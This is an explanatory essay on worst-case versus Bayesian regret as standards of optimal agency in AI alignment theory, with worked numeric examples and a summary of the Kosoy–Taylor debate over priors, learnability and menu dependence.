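# Worst-case regret bounds and Bayesian averaging as standards of optimal agency

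## What do expected utility, regret and Bayesian regret measure?

Worst-case regret and Bayesian averaging are two standards for judging how well an agent acts in a world it does not fully know. The worst-case standard requires an agent to do nearly as well as possible in every world on some list, while the Bayesian standard requires it to do well on average over the list, with more weight on the likelier worlds. Both grew out of the statistical decision theory that Abraham Wald and Leonard Savage developed around 1950, and both now appear in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Researchers in the learning-theoretic programme associated with Vanessa Kosoy look for guarantees that hold in every environment of a class, while other alignment theorists start from an agent that maximises expected utility under a single probability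 distribution. Theorems from the two approaches can look unrelated, but much of the apparent difference comes from definitions.

### Environments, policies and priors

An agent acts, its environment returns an observation (which may include a reward), and the agent acts again. The history is the record of all actions and observations so far.

An *environment*, written μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation, given the history and the agent's action. A row of slot machines, which theorists call a bandit, is a simple environment because the odds of a payout depend only on the lever the player just pulled. A poker opponent is a harder one because the opponent's play can depend on every earlier hand. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives the agent's next action after each history, and it may involve randomness.

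The agent does not know which environment it faces. It has a *hypothesis class*, the set of environments a guarantee is meant to cover, and it may also have a *prior* β, a probability distribution over that class. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) points out that a prior can represent either the agent's opinion about which environment is likely or a real random process that selects the environment. The formulas are the same either way, but if the process is real, the agent will actually earn the average score over many draws, while if the prior is an opinion, the average is only as trustworthy as that opinion.

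A small example illustrates most of what follows. The class has two environments, and the agent acts once. In environment 1, action A gives a reward of 1 and action B gives 0. In environment 2, these rewards are swapped. A safe action, S, gives 0.6 in both environments. The prior puts probability 0.9 on environment 1 and 0.1 on environment 2.

### Scoring a policy

The *expected utility* of a policy in a known environment, U(π, μ), is the total reward it earns there on average over chance events. Under a prior, one averages again, this time over environments:

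U(π, β) = Σ β(μ) U(π, μ), summing over every μ in the class.

Action A has expected utility 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. S has 0.6 and B has 0.1, so an agent that maximises expected utility plays A.

Raw utility has an awkward feature as a grade. A score of 0.6 is poor where 1 was available and perfect where nothing better than 0.6 was. Regret corrects for this. Imagine an oracle that knows the environment before it acts, and write U*(μ) for the best expected utility that any policy can reach in μ. The *regret* of a policy in that environment is its shortfall from the oracle:

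R(π, μ) = U*(μ) − U(π, μ).

Regret is never negative, and it is zero only for a policy that is optimal in μ. It is a separate number for each environment, though, so comparing policies requires some way of combining the numbers. *Worst-case regret* is the largest of them, the maximum of R(π, μ) over the class. *Bayesian regret* is their average under the prior:

L(π, β) = Σ β(μ) R(π, μ).

| Action | Utility in environment 1 | Utility in environment 2 | Expected utility | Regret in environment 1 | Regret in environment 2 | Worst-case regret | Bayesian regret |
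|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| S | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

An agent that minimises Bayesian regret plays A, and an agent that minimises worst-case regret plays S. Both calculate correctly from the same table, but the first minimises average regret under its prior and the second minimises the largest possible regret.

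The *minimax regret* is the smallest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve. Here it is 0.4, and randomising does not lower it. The regrets in the two environments add up to 1 for A, 1 for B and 0.8 for S, so any mixture of the three has a total of at least 0.8 and therefore a regret of at least 0.4 in at least one environment. Without S, randomising would help, because choosing between A and B with a fair coin gives a regret of 0.5 in each environment, while either action alone has a worst-case regret of 1. Under a fixed prior, randomising is never necessary because, as Kleine Buening and colleagues note, some deterministic policy always reaches the highest expected utility.

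Only the agent that maximizes expected utility uses the prior. If environment 1 has probability w, this agent chooses A when w is above 0.6, B when w is below 0.4, and S in between. The minimax agent chooses S whatever w is, so in this example the two agents agree when w is between 0.4 and 0.6.

An appendix to *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) describes a game in which one policy always succeeds and returns 75, while the returns of five riskier policies average 80 in every environment. Under any prior, at least one of the five has an expected return of at least 80, so an agent that maximises expected return never picks the safe policy. The appendix presents this as an argument for minimax regret. But picking one of the five at random gives an expected return of 80 in every environment, and therefore lower regret than the safe policy in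 all of them. Minimax regret favours the safe policy only if the agent cannot choose at random. The safe policy's real advantage is that it never fails outright, which expected return does not measure.

A *per-environment guarantee* is a looser statement that gives each environment its own regret bound. For example, it might say that action A has regret 0 in environment 1 and at most 1 in environment 2. In a finite class, the largest of these bounds is also a worst-case bound. In an infinite class, the bounds may grow without limit, so a policy can have a finite guarantee in each environment but no worst-case guarantee.

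The conflict between A and S also occurs in trained systems. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) considers a simulated mouse that learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. Always running to the corner earns almost the best possible average, but it has high regret in the few mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. The paper proves that a corner-seeking policy can count as approximately optimal on expected utility if those mazes' share of training is no larger than the optimiser's margin of error. A policy within the same margin of the minimax regret cannot be far from optimal on any mix of mazes. In the paper's experiments, regret-based training methods were more robust than the standard method, though they did not always find a minimax policy.

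The theorem is this strong partly because the mouse can see the maze, so one policy, going wherever the cheese is, has zero regret in every maze. The minimax regret is therefore zero, and a policy whose worst-case regret is close to that is close to optimal in every maze. The agent choosing between A, B and S has no zero-regret policy, so it could reach the minimax regret exactly and still fall 0.4 short of the optimum in both environments.

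### Why the lowest Bayesian regret means the highest expected utility

In the table, A comes first on expected utility and first on Bayesian regret, and B comes last on both. Writing out the definition of Bayesian regret shows why:

L(π, β) = Σ β(μ) U*(μ) − U(π, β).

The sum on the right is the oracle's average score, which does not depend on the policy π. In the example the oracle always gets 1, so the Bayesian regrets are 1 − 0.9, 1 − 0.1 and 1 − 0.6. Subtracting every policy's expected utility from the same constant only reverses their order, so the policy with the highest expected utility has the lowest Bayesian regret. Theorists call it the *Bayes-optimal policy* for β and write it π*(β). The economist Manski, in *Credible Planning under Uncertainty*, makes this observation about government planners with a subjective probability distribution. *Minimax decision rules for planning under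 uncertainty* (2022) gives the version for costs, where minimising expected regret is the same problem as minimising expected cost.

Minimising Bayesian regret is therefore equivalent to maximising expected utility, provided both use the same prior and the oracle's expected utility is finite. The difference is that Bayesian regret measures how far the agent falls short of the oracle on average. An expected utility of 0.9 means little on its own, while a Bayesian regret of 0.1 means that even full knowledge of the environment would add only 0.1 on average.

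Nothing similar holds for worst-case regret, because the oracle's score can differ between environments and those differences don't cancel when one takes a maximum instead of an average. Worst-case regret therefore depends on which actions are available, including actions nobody takes. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) makes this explicit by defining regret relative to a stated menu of acts. If the example also includes an action D that pays 0 in environment 1 and 2 in environment 2, the best available payoff in environment 2 becomes 2. The worst-case regret of S then rises from 0.4 to 1.4 while that of B stays at 1, so B now ranks above S on this measure. The expected utilities of S and B are still 0.6 and 0.1, and the Bayesian regret of every original action rises by the same 0.1, so the order of the original actions doesn't change on either of these measures.

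Bayesian regret also splits into two parts with quite different causes. Write U*(β) for the expected utility of the Bayes-optimal policy. Kleine Buening and colleagues give the identity

L(π, β) = L(π*(β), β) + (U*(β) − U(π, β)).

The term L(π*(β), β) is the regret that remains when the agent makes the best possible use of its prior. The agent cannot remove it without more information. The difference U*(β) − U(π, β) is the regret added by making a worse decision than the prior allows. For action S, the total regret of 0.4 consists of 0.1 from the first term and 0.3 from the second. Switching from S to A removes the 0.3. The remaining 0.1 comes from the one time in ten that the agent takes A in environment 2.

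Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest using the avoidable part to measure what an agent loses by computing its policy only approximately or by holding the wrong prior. Suppose an agent thinks the two environments equally likely. It plays S, the best choice under that prior, since A and B would each earn an expected 0.5. If the environments in fact have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the agent loses an expected 0.3 because of its mistaken prior. For the mouse that can see its maze, ignorance accounts for none of the Bayesian regret, so all of it is avoidable.

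One link between averages and worst cases follows directly from the formula for L. For a fixed policy, Bayesian regret is a weighted average of its regrets, so it is largest when the prior puts all its weight on the environment where the policy does worst. A policy's worst-case regret is thus its largest Bayesian regret over all priors: 1 for A, 0.4 for S. (Whether the minimax regret also equals the Bayesian regret that the hardest single prior forces on every policy is a separate matter, which needs a minimax theorem.)

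### Worst utility, worst regret and proved bounds

People use "worst-case" for at least three things. An agent can maximise the lowest utility it could get, a rule known as maximin, or minimise the largest regret it could have. A theorist can also prove that a particular policy's regret stays below a stated figure in every environment, without asking whether that policy is the best one.

Manski remarks that people sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret, and that the two generally differ. They agree when the best attainable utility is the same in every environment. In the A/B/S example, the oracle gets 1 in both environments, so S has both the highest worst-case utility, 0.6, and the lowest worst-case regret, 0.4.

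Maximin and minimax regret give different results if we add an environment 3 in which every action has utility 0. The worst-case utility of A, B and S is now 0, so maximin ranks them equally, although nothing has changed in the two environments where the choice matters. Regret in environment 3 is 0 for every action, because no action could have done better there. The worst-case regrets are therefore still 1, 1 and 0.4, and minimax regret still selects S. Kleine Buening and colleagues work with regret for this reason. If the agent is scored on raw utility, an adversary who can pick any environment will pick one with no rewards, a solution they call absurd. Abdel Sadek and colleagues likewise show that maximin can leave an agent with a wrong goal when even the best policy gets a low return in some situations.

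There is a little evidence that the choice between these rules also affects average performance. In a simulation with six costs drawn at random between 0 and 1, *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* reports an expected cost of 0.3286 for minimax regret and 0.3429 for minimax cost, the counterpart of maximin. The expected cost is about 4 per cent lower with minimax regret, but the simulation covers only one family of artificial problems.

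A proved bound does not select a policy, because more than one policy can satisfy it. For example, both S and the fair coin between A and B have worst-case regret of at most 0.5. Learning theorists normally prove an upper bound on a particular algorithm's regret and, separately, a lower bound that no algorithm can beat on the whole class. When the two bounds match up to constant factors, the algorithm is close to minimax, though usually nobody has computed the exact minimax policy.

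Many results in alignment theory are deliberately stated for every policy with low regret. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, an introduction to a theory whose hypotheses are sets of probability distributions instead of single ones, explains why. Finding the Bayes-optimal policy is usually computationally intractable, so a real system is more likely to reach low regret than to be exactly Bayes-optimal. A theorem about every low-regret policy therefore covers more of the agents that people might build. Its author uses the Bayes-optimal policy instead when the more general theorem is too hard to prove.

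### From a regret bound to a number of rounds

Suppose the agent now plays T rounds in the same environment instead of one, and sees its payoffs. *Cumulative regret* is the total shortfall over the T rounds, and average regret is that total divided by T.

The conflict between A and S matters much less when the game is repeated. An agent that plays A in round one learns from the payoff which environment it is in and can play the right action from then on. Its cumulative regret is 0 in environment 1 and 1 in environment 2, however long the game lasts. An agent that always plays S accumulates regret of 0.4 per round, so after three rounds its worst-case regret is 1.2, which is higher than the first agent's 1. This depends on the first mistake doing no lasting damage. If a wrong first move eliminated all later reward, more rounds would not help.

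*Sample complexity* is the number of observations or rounds an agent needs to come within a stated distance of optimal. In the example one round is enough, because a single payoff settles the matter. Real payoffs are noisy, and in many standard problems the best achievable worst-case regret grows like the square root of T. Take a policy whose cumulative regret is at most 10√T in every environment. Its average regret is at most 10√T / T, or 10/√T:

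| Rounds | Bound on cumulative regret | Bound on average regret |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 |

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound is uninformative at 100 rounds. At 10,000 rounds it guarantees an average regret of at most 0.1, and making that guarantee ten times tighter requires a hundred times as many rounds. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) state the general rule for learning in episodes, where each attempt starts afresh, in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*. If cumulative regret over K episodes is at most f × K^(1−α), then about (f/ε)^(1/α) episodes are enough to come within ε of optimal. With f = 10, α = 1/2 and ε = 0.1, this again gives 10,000.

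Low average regret over a run does not identify one good policy at the end of it. But if the agent picks at random one of the policies it used during the run, the expected shortfall of that policy equals the run's average regret. A guarantee with high probability takes more rounds. To be 90 per cent sure that the chosen policy falls no more than 0.1 short, it is enough to reduce the expected shortfall to 0.01, because a quantity that is never negative and averages 0.01 can exceed 0.1 at most a tenth of the time. With the bound above, that takes a million rounds.

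A purely asymptotic result gives no such figure. An agent in the repeated example could play B for the first trillion rounds, whatever happens, and only then act on what it has seen. Its average regret would go to zero in both environments as T grows, but it would be useless in environment 1 for those first trillion rounds. The definition of a *learnable* class is also asymptotic. It requires some family of policies whose normalised regret (regret rescaled so that it does not grow merely because the horizon does) goes to zero in every environment as the horizon lengthens, however long that takes.

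Even when a result gives an explicit rate, that rate may apply only after the algorithm has collected a certain amount of data, which Zhang and colleagues call the burn-in cost. For one well-known algorithm, the burn-in is on the order of S³AH³ episodes, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps per episode. With 100 states, 10 actions and 10 steps, that is ten billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Zhang and colleagues proved that a modified version of another algorithm has the optimal rate, up to logarithms, from the first episode. On the same problem, again ignoring constants and logarithms, this version needs about a million episodes to bring the agent within 1 point of the best score on a 10-point scale.

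The conversion works less well for per-environment guarantees. Suppose the bound is C(μ)√T, with C equal to 1 in an easy environment and 100 in a hard one. Coming within 0.1 of optimal takes 100 rounds in the easy environment and a million in the hard one, so an agent that does not know which environment it is in does not know when to stop. The sample complexity that such a conversion suggests can also be unachievable. In *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning*, Tirinzoni, Al-Marjani and Kaufmann (2022) constructed a problem in which no algorithm that reliably returns a near-optimal policy can achieve it.

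Even a worst-case regret bound doesn't determine how losses are spread across rounds. A cumulative regret of 1,000 over 10,000 rounds could come from losing 1 in each of 1,000 rounds or 0.1 in every round. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) gives the example of drug treatment, where the difference is between rare severe complications and frequent minor side effects.

A stricter notion of sample complexity counts every round, over an unlimited future, in which the agent falls more than ε short of the optimum. A regret bound does not imply a cap on that count. For a small enough ε, no algorithm can have both a finite cap and an average expected regret that goes to zero across all two-armed bandits with win-or-lose payoffs. To keep regret low in every such bandit, an agent must keep testing the arm that looks worse, in case it is actually better. If that arm is in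 fact worse by more than ε, each test adds to the count, which then grows without limit.

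## What are the arguments for each standard?

Averaging gives an agent the rule it needs for ranking its options, and the classical argument for expected utility is that rival rules rank options inconsistently. The case for per-environment guarantees is that people about to rely on an agent need to know how it will do in the one environment where they will run it, which they may not be able to infer from its average performance over many possible environments.

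### Kosoy's three reasons

Kosoy starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more prior weight to those with shorter descriptions (the Solomonoff prior), updates by Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility. No computer could run it, but it is the averaging standard in pure form. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy points out that AIXI is Bayes-optimal by definition but need not be optimal in any sense in any particular environment. She asks instead for a proof that the agent approaches optimal behaviour whichever environment in the class is the true one, which statisticians call a frequentist guarantee. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, this guarantee is usually a regret bound.

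Kosoy's first reason rests on her proposal that an agent has learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal conditional on that fact. Learning which of several hypotheses is true then means converging to the best behaviour for the true one, and a theorem that this happens for every hypothesis is a per-environment guarantee. The regret bound also gives the speed of learning. That matters for an AI that is supposed to learn human values, because its designers need to know whether it will get enough information to learn them in a practical amount of time.

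Kosoy's definition requires the guarantee to hold across the whole class of environments, which rules out agents that behave optimally in only some of them by luck. A mouse that always runs to the top-left corner behaves optimally in every maze with the cheese there, though it has learned nothing about cheese. It doesn't meet the definition because the class also includes mazes where the cheese is somewhere else. The definition is also strict about agents that can't act on what they know. An agent could become certain which environment it is in and still act badly because the best policy is too hard to compute, and by this definition it would not have learned which environment it is in.

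The second reason is that a Bayes-optimal algorithm does well on average across a large collection of possible universes, but we only observe one universe, and it may not even be in the collection. Kosoy says it isn't clear why a Bayes-optimal algorithm should do especially well in our universe, or why the algorithms that do well here should be Bayes-optimal.

A Bayesian can reasonably reply that if the prior expresses everything the agent knows, expected performance is the best available estimate of performance in the actual universe. Similarly, a doctor makes no mistake in using averages over many patients to choose a treatment for one. But the doctor's averages come from real patients, and we have no sample of universes from which to calculate an average. The objection is therefore strongest when the prior is partly a convention.

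AIXI's prior is partly a convention, because the length of a description depends on the programming language used to write it. Switching languages changes each description length by at most a constant number of bits, but a difference of 20 bits changes a hypothesis's weight by a factor of about a million. Shane Legg and Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as essentially its expected utility under the Solomonoff prior, and Kosoy notes that no useful theorem limits how much this score changes with the language.

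The third reason comes from evolution. Our ancestors survived by gathering berries and running away from lions, yet their descendants write code and design rockets. Kosoy takes this as a hint that some per-environment guarantee is a key property of intelligent agents.

This is the weakest of the three arguments. The savannah and the launch pad are different environments in the everyday sense, but in the technical sense they can be parts of one environment with the same laws of physics. An agent with a good prior for our physics could cope with both without having any guarantee for other universes.

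### An agent that never lifts its arm

Kosoy also objects to Bayesian averaging because it can lead to what she calls "Bayesian paranoia". An agent with a simple prior may think it plausible that lifting its left arm will send it to hell. It will then never lift that arm, so it will never find out that the idea was wrong.

Some invented numbers show how the agent gets stuck. Suppose the hell hypothesis has probability 0.01. If it is false, using the arm is worth 1 a day. If it is true, lifting the arm costs 1,000 a day for ever. Lifting the arm then has an expected value of

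0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01 a day,

so the Bayes-optimal policy is to keep the arm down. While the arm stays down, both hypotheses predict exactly the same observations, and Bayes' rule leaves the probability at 0.01. If the arm is in fact harmless, the agent has a regret of 1 every day for as long as it runs. A longer horizon doesn't help either, because the possible gain and the possible loss grow together.

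An ordinary prior can produce this. Under a prior that halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit of description, a hypothesis ten bits longer than its harmless rival still gets about a thousandth of the rival's weight. If hell is more than about a thousand times as bad as the arm is useful, the agent will keep the arm down.

One can reply that the agent is behaving correctly. If there really were a one in a hundred chance of hell, nobody should lift the arm, so the fault is in the prior, not the averaging. I think this reply is correct but incomplete, and the per-environment standard can't avoid the difficulty without some drawback either.

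No policy can have low regret in both the harmless world and the hellish one, because the only way to tell them apart is to take the action that is fatal in the hellish one. Anyone who wants a regret guarantee has to leave the hellish world out of the class of worlds it covers, and that is also a judgement about which worlds are plausible.

Kosoy more or less accepts this. She suspects that our intuitive notion of rationality includes some optimism, and that optimism has a good track record. Early experimenters with electricity, magnetism and chemical reactions arguably knew too little physics to be sure they would not destroy the world, but they had few other ways to make progress. Physicists raised specific fears, such as Edward Teller's suggestion that an atom bomb might set off fusion in the whole atmosphere, only once they knew enough to identify a danger. The track record is weaker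 evidence than it looks, because nobody would have survived to record an experiment that destroyed the world. Kosoy adds that her argument is not a reason to stop worrying about existential risks.

The arm example also shows that knowing an agent is Bayes-optimal tells us little about its behaviour. In a discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a paper on the dangers of exploration, a reader asks why we shouldn't just use Bayes-optimality instead of asymptotic optimality. The reply is that one can't say much about how far a Bayesian agent will explore or how much it will learn, because that depends on its prior, and almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior. The choice of utility function raises a similar problem. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* observes that one can arguably give any policy a utility function that rewards following exactly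 that policy, which makes it Bayes-optimal under every prior. A defender of averaging therefore has to defend a particular prior and utility function.

### Could evolution have supplied the prior?

In 2018 Kosoy argued about this with Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher. Taylor proposed giving up on asymptotic optimality, at least for decisions on the scale of nuclear war, and using something more like AIXI with a fixed prior. Learning theory might help people choose the prior, but Taylor did not expect it to directly produce an algorithm anyone would be happy to trust with big decisions.

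One of Kosoy's two objections to dropping the demand for regret bounds was that Bayes-optimality is also computationally hard to achieve. Approaching it seemed feasible for certain learnable classes but not in general, although she had no proof at the time. By 2023 she could say more firmly that once environments contain irreversible transitions, even approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard for a small number of deterministic hypotheses, so no polynomial-time method can do it in general unless P equals NP.

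Her other objection was that purely Bayesian properties explain too little about why intelligent agents outcompete agents that run on instinct, and how evolution could produce general intelligence in a rather restricted environment. Kosoy thought both were much easier to explain if intelligence is effective in all or most environments than if it is only good on average over some very broad collection of them.

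Taylor did not see why. Suppose a simple AIXI-like design takes a prior as a setting, and an animal running it with some simple prior does pretty well in our world. Evolution may then produce that animal, even though its design has no guarantee in almost all environments. Kosoy replied that a theory of intelligence should not make the agent's success in our world a coincidence, since people worry that a hostile AI would kill us in this universe, not just in counterfactual ones. Taylor answered that the success is no coincidence, because evolution tries lots of priors and selects among them.

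This answer works for the tasks on which selection acted, but it is less complete for tasks like building rockets. Many priors would give the same predictions about berries and lions but different ones about orbital mechanics, and selection on the savannah could not have favoured one of these priors over another on the basis of those differences. Simplicity might favour the more general priors, if evolution can find a short prior that captures broad regularities of physics more easily than a long list of facts about lions. This requires that such a short prior exists.

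On this narrower point the two nearly agreed. Taylor accepted that if good simple priors exist, evolution explains why an evolved agent has one. Taylor also accepted that evolution doesn't explain why any simple prior does well in our universe. Bayesian theory can't prove that one does. The closest thing to a proof covers agents with unlimited computing power, which could be born knowing physics if physics is simple enough. There is no similar argument for agents with limited computing power, such as animals.

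Elsewhere in the discussion, Kosoy described three properties an evolved prior should have. It should be simple, or evolution would struggle to find it. It should assign high probability to the true environment. It should also be approximately learnable, because otherwise that high probability would not lead to good performance. Learnability is itself a condition on regret, so this description of a good prior still involves regret.

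The exchange stopped there, and neither side had offered a theorem. Taylor seems right that human success does not by itself require a guarantee covering other universes. Kosoy's demand makes more sense for a newly designed agent, because its designers can't point to millions of years of selection in our world and need some other reason to expect it to do well here.

Another objection in the same discussion was that the human brain looks like an enormous kludge of heuristics, which would make our success evidence against a simple theory. Kosoy replied that if intelligence were a pile of unrelated tricks, each tailored to one problem, then trial and error on one set of problems should produce an agent that solves those problems and almost nothing else. If there is a simple general algorithm, trial and error has a fair chance of finding it, which would make it much less surprising that a species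 that evolved on the savannah has landed on the moon.

Another participant preferred a view in between, in which intelligence consists of many innovations that each help a little across a fairly broad range of tasks. The participant compared this to the human body, which has no simple core but has many features that are useful for many kinds of physical work. Kosoy thought the body does have a simple core (a spine, jointed arms and legs, hands with fingers) but found the intermediate view plausible. She added that only a few of the innovations probably matter if one measures performance coarsely, for instance by regret up to logarithmic factors. If the intermediate view is right, the moon landing is only modest evidence for any general guarantee.

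### The axioms behind averaging

The best-known argument for expected utility starts from conditions that a consistent set of preferences ought to meet and shows that only an expected-utility maximiser meets them. It uses no premises about evolution or learning.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the first such theorem in the 1940s. Their agent can compare any two lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities. If it prefers P to Q and Q to R, it prefers P to R, and some mixture of P and R is exactly as good to it as Q, so no outcome is infinitely good or bad. The agent also satisfies independence, which means that if it prefers P to Q, it prefers a coin flip between P and any lottery R to the same coin flip between Q and R. An agent that meets these conditions acts as if it had assigned each outcome a number and always chose the lottery with the highest expected number.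 The numbers are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

This theorem takes the probabilities as given, so it doesn't show where a prior comes from. Savage's 1954 theorem derives both utilities and probabilities from preferences among actions whose results depend on an unknown state of the world. Its central condition, the sure-thing principle, is that if two actions have the same result in some states, the choice between them should not depend on what that shared result is. Minimax regret violates this condition. If two actions both have a regret of 5 in one environment, and regrets of 1 and 2 respectively in another, minimax regret ranks them equally. If the shared regret were 0 instead, it would rank the first action higher.

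The rule can also go round in circles. Take three actions and three environments:

| Action | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| G | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| H | 2 | 0 | 1 |

When an agent chooses between F and G without randomising, F has a worst-case regret of 1 and G has one of 2, so the agent takes F. By the same calculation it takes G over H, and H over F. If it holds F, it will pay 0.1 to swap F for H, another 0.1 to swap H for G, and another 0.1 to swap G for F. It then holds F again and is 0.3 poorer. This can't happen to an agent that maximises expected utility, because that agent gives each action a single number, and ranking actions by those numbers can't produce a cycle.

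The trick works only on an agent that treats each swap as a fresh decision. If the agent applies minimax regret once, to plans for the whole sequence, it will not choose to make all three swaps, because that plan leaves it 0.3 worse off in every environment than refusing them all. Learning theorists normally calculate regret for whole policies, so this objection does not apply to their bounds.

The axioms also give averaging only limited support. By Savage's theorem, a consistent agent acts as if it had some prior, but that prior need not be good. For example, the agent that never lifts its arm satisfies every axiom.

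Kosoy regards coherence theorems as important evidence for expected utility, but not as watertight proof that it is philosophically correct. She therefore thinks critics miss the point when they attack individual axioms, as they often do. She gives more weight to the theories that people have built on expected utility, including control theory, game theory and reinforcement learning. Her method is to start from plausible assumptions, build a theory, and see whether it is rich, explanatory and useful. This is a reasonable defence of expected utility as a working assumption, and it leaves her free to revise the assumption, as she does in infra-Bayesianism.

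### How an extra option can reverse a choice

The most persistent objection to minimax regret as a rule for choosing is its dependence on the menu. Adding action D to the earlier example reversed the ranking of S and B, and an extra option can also change which of the old ones the agent picks. Suppose an agent must choose between X, which pays 10 in environment 1 and 0 in environment 2, and Y, which pays 4 and 5. It can't randomise. X has a worst-case regret of 5 and Y has one of 6, so the agent picks X. Now add Z, which pays 0 and 12:

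| Action | Payoffs | Worst-case regret without Z | Worst-case regret with Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10, 0 | 5 | 12 |
| Y | 4, 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Z | 0, 12 | – | 10 |

Adding Z makes the agent switch from X to Y, even though X and Y haven't changed and the agent doesn't want Z. An agent that maximises expected utility prefers X to Y whenever environment 1 has a probability above 5/11, whether or not Z is available.

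This version of the example relies on the ban on randomising. Choosing between X and Z with a fair coin has expected payoffs of 5 and 6, which beats Y in both environments, so an agent that could randomise would never choose Y. But allowing randomisation doesn't remove the general problem. With only X and Y on the menu, the minimax agent plays X with probability 6/11 and Y otherwise, for a worst-case regret of about 2.7. If we add an option W that pays −10 and 11, the agent's best policy is to play Y every time, with a regret of 6 in both environments. Anyone who controls the menu can therefore change the agent's choices by adding options that it will never take.

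The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954. That same year, the mathematician John Milnor compared several rules for choosing without probabilities by the conditions each one meets. Minimax regret fails the condition that a new option should not change the ranking of the old ones. Maximin meets that condition but fails another that minimax regret meets, which is that adding the same amount to every action's payoff in one environment should not change the ranking. For example, maximin picks Y over X because Y's lowest payoff is 4 and X's is 0. If 10 is added to both payoffs in environment 2, maximin picks X, because X's lowest payoff is now 10 and Y's is still 4. Expected utility meets both conditions, but it needs a prior.

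Later defenders of minimax regret accept the dependence on the menu and try to limit it. In 2011, the economist Jörg Stoye axiomatised the rule using a weaker condition, under which adding an option that isn't the best in any environment can't change the choice among the old ones. Z and W are both the best option in environment 2, so the weaker condition allows them to change the choice. Stoye also reads the dependence on irrelevant options as a sign that the decision-maker perceives ambiguity, meaning that no single prior represents what they believe. Minimax regret is therefore a coherent rule with clear axioms, but this doesn't show that the switch from X to Y is sensible, and someone willing to commit to a prior has no reason to accept it.

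### Using regret as a test

Chernoff's objection applies to agents that choose by minimising worst-case regret, but an agent can satisfy a regret bound without choosing that way. Designers can build an agent that maximises expected utility under a prior, then prove that its regret is small in every environment of a class. The agent never calculates regret, so adding an option can't reverse its preference between X and Y. The bound gives the designers a guarantee that doesn't follow from the definition of Bayes-optimality.

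Bayesian regret can also serve as a test for agents that are not Bayesian. Kosoy claims that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have Bayesian regret that vanishes in the limit, relative to some natural prior. She believes this includes deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks without explicitly updating a prior. However, nobody yet knows how to describe the right prior or the rate of convergence.

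The result of a test still depends on which options are available, but this is mostly reasonable for a test. If the pass mark is a worst-case regret of 5, X passes when Y is the only alternative and fails once Z is available, because an agent that chooses X could then miss out on 12. The earlier problem returns if designers adopt whichever of several algorithms has the smallest worst-case bound. They are then choosing by minimax regret, so a new option could reverse their choice between two existing algorithms.

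A test also has to be one that a good agent can pass. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives the example of an agent that earns a reward only after typing a secret password of binary digits, and that has to start again after each wrong attempt. A 20-digit password has about a million possible values, so any agent that starts with no information, including the Bayes-optimal agent, needs about half a million attempts on average. Such an agent can't meet a regret bound that depends only modestly on the length of the environment's description and the number of steps it takes to get from one state to another. Both numbers are small here, because the description needs only 20 bits beyond a fixed program and an agent that knows the password can type it in 20 steps. Kosoy therefore sees the example as a problem with the way people usually define guarantees, not with the agent.

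Kosoy and Taylor disagree about what someone should have to prove before calling an agent intelligent or trusting it. They do not disagree about whether the agent should maximise expected utility, since Kosoy lists that under the heading "Nonproblem". Taylor thinks a prior that suits our world can be enough, even if the agent would do badly in most other worlds. Kosoy wants a theorem that covers every environment in a class, but such a theorem is useful to us only if our world is in that class or close enough to an environment in it.

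## When does doing well on average mean doing well in each environment?

How well an agent's Bayesian regret predicts its regret in one particular environment depends mainly on the weight the prior gives that environment. If the environments in a class can be listed one by one, low average regret and low regret in each environment are equivalent in the limit, but the agent may need vastly more time in some environments than in others. In a continuous class, average regret can approach zero while regret in some environments stays high.

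### What an unlikely environment costs

A policy that does well in every environment also does well on average. Bayesian regret is the average of a policy's regrets across environments, weighted by the prior, so if a policy's regret is at most B in every environment of a class, its Bayesian regret is also at most B under every prior over the class.

The converse comes at a price. No term in the sum Σ β(ν) R(π, ν) that defines Bayesian regret is negative, so no single term can exceed the total. For any environment μ with positive weight,

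β(μ) R(π, μ) ≤ L(π, β), and therefore R(π, μ) ≤ L(π, β) / β(μ).

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and regret is averaged over rounds, so it cannot exceed 1. An agent with a Bayesian regret of 0.001 has a regret of at most 0.002 in an environment of weight 1/2. In an environment of weight 1/1024, the inequality gives a bound of 1.024, which guarantees nothing because it is above the maximum possible regret.

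No tighter inequality holds without further assumptions, because some policies meet this one exactly. For example, action A in the earlier A/B/S example has a Bayesian regret of 0.1, all of it from environment 2, which has weight 0.1. Its regret there is therefore 0.1/0.1 = 1, the largest value the inequality allows.

Under a prior that halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit of description, each bit doubles the bound that Bayesian regret places on regret under that hypothesis. If Bayesian regret falls like 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, the agent needs four times as many rounds to offset each doubling. Ten extra bits multiply the number of rounds needed by 4¹⁰, or about a million.

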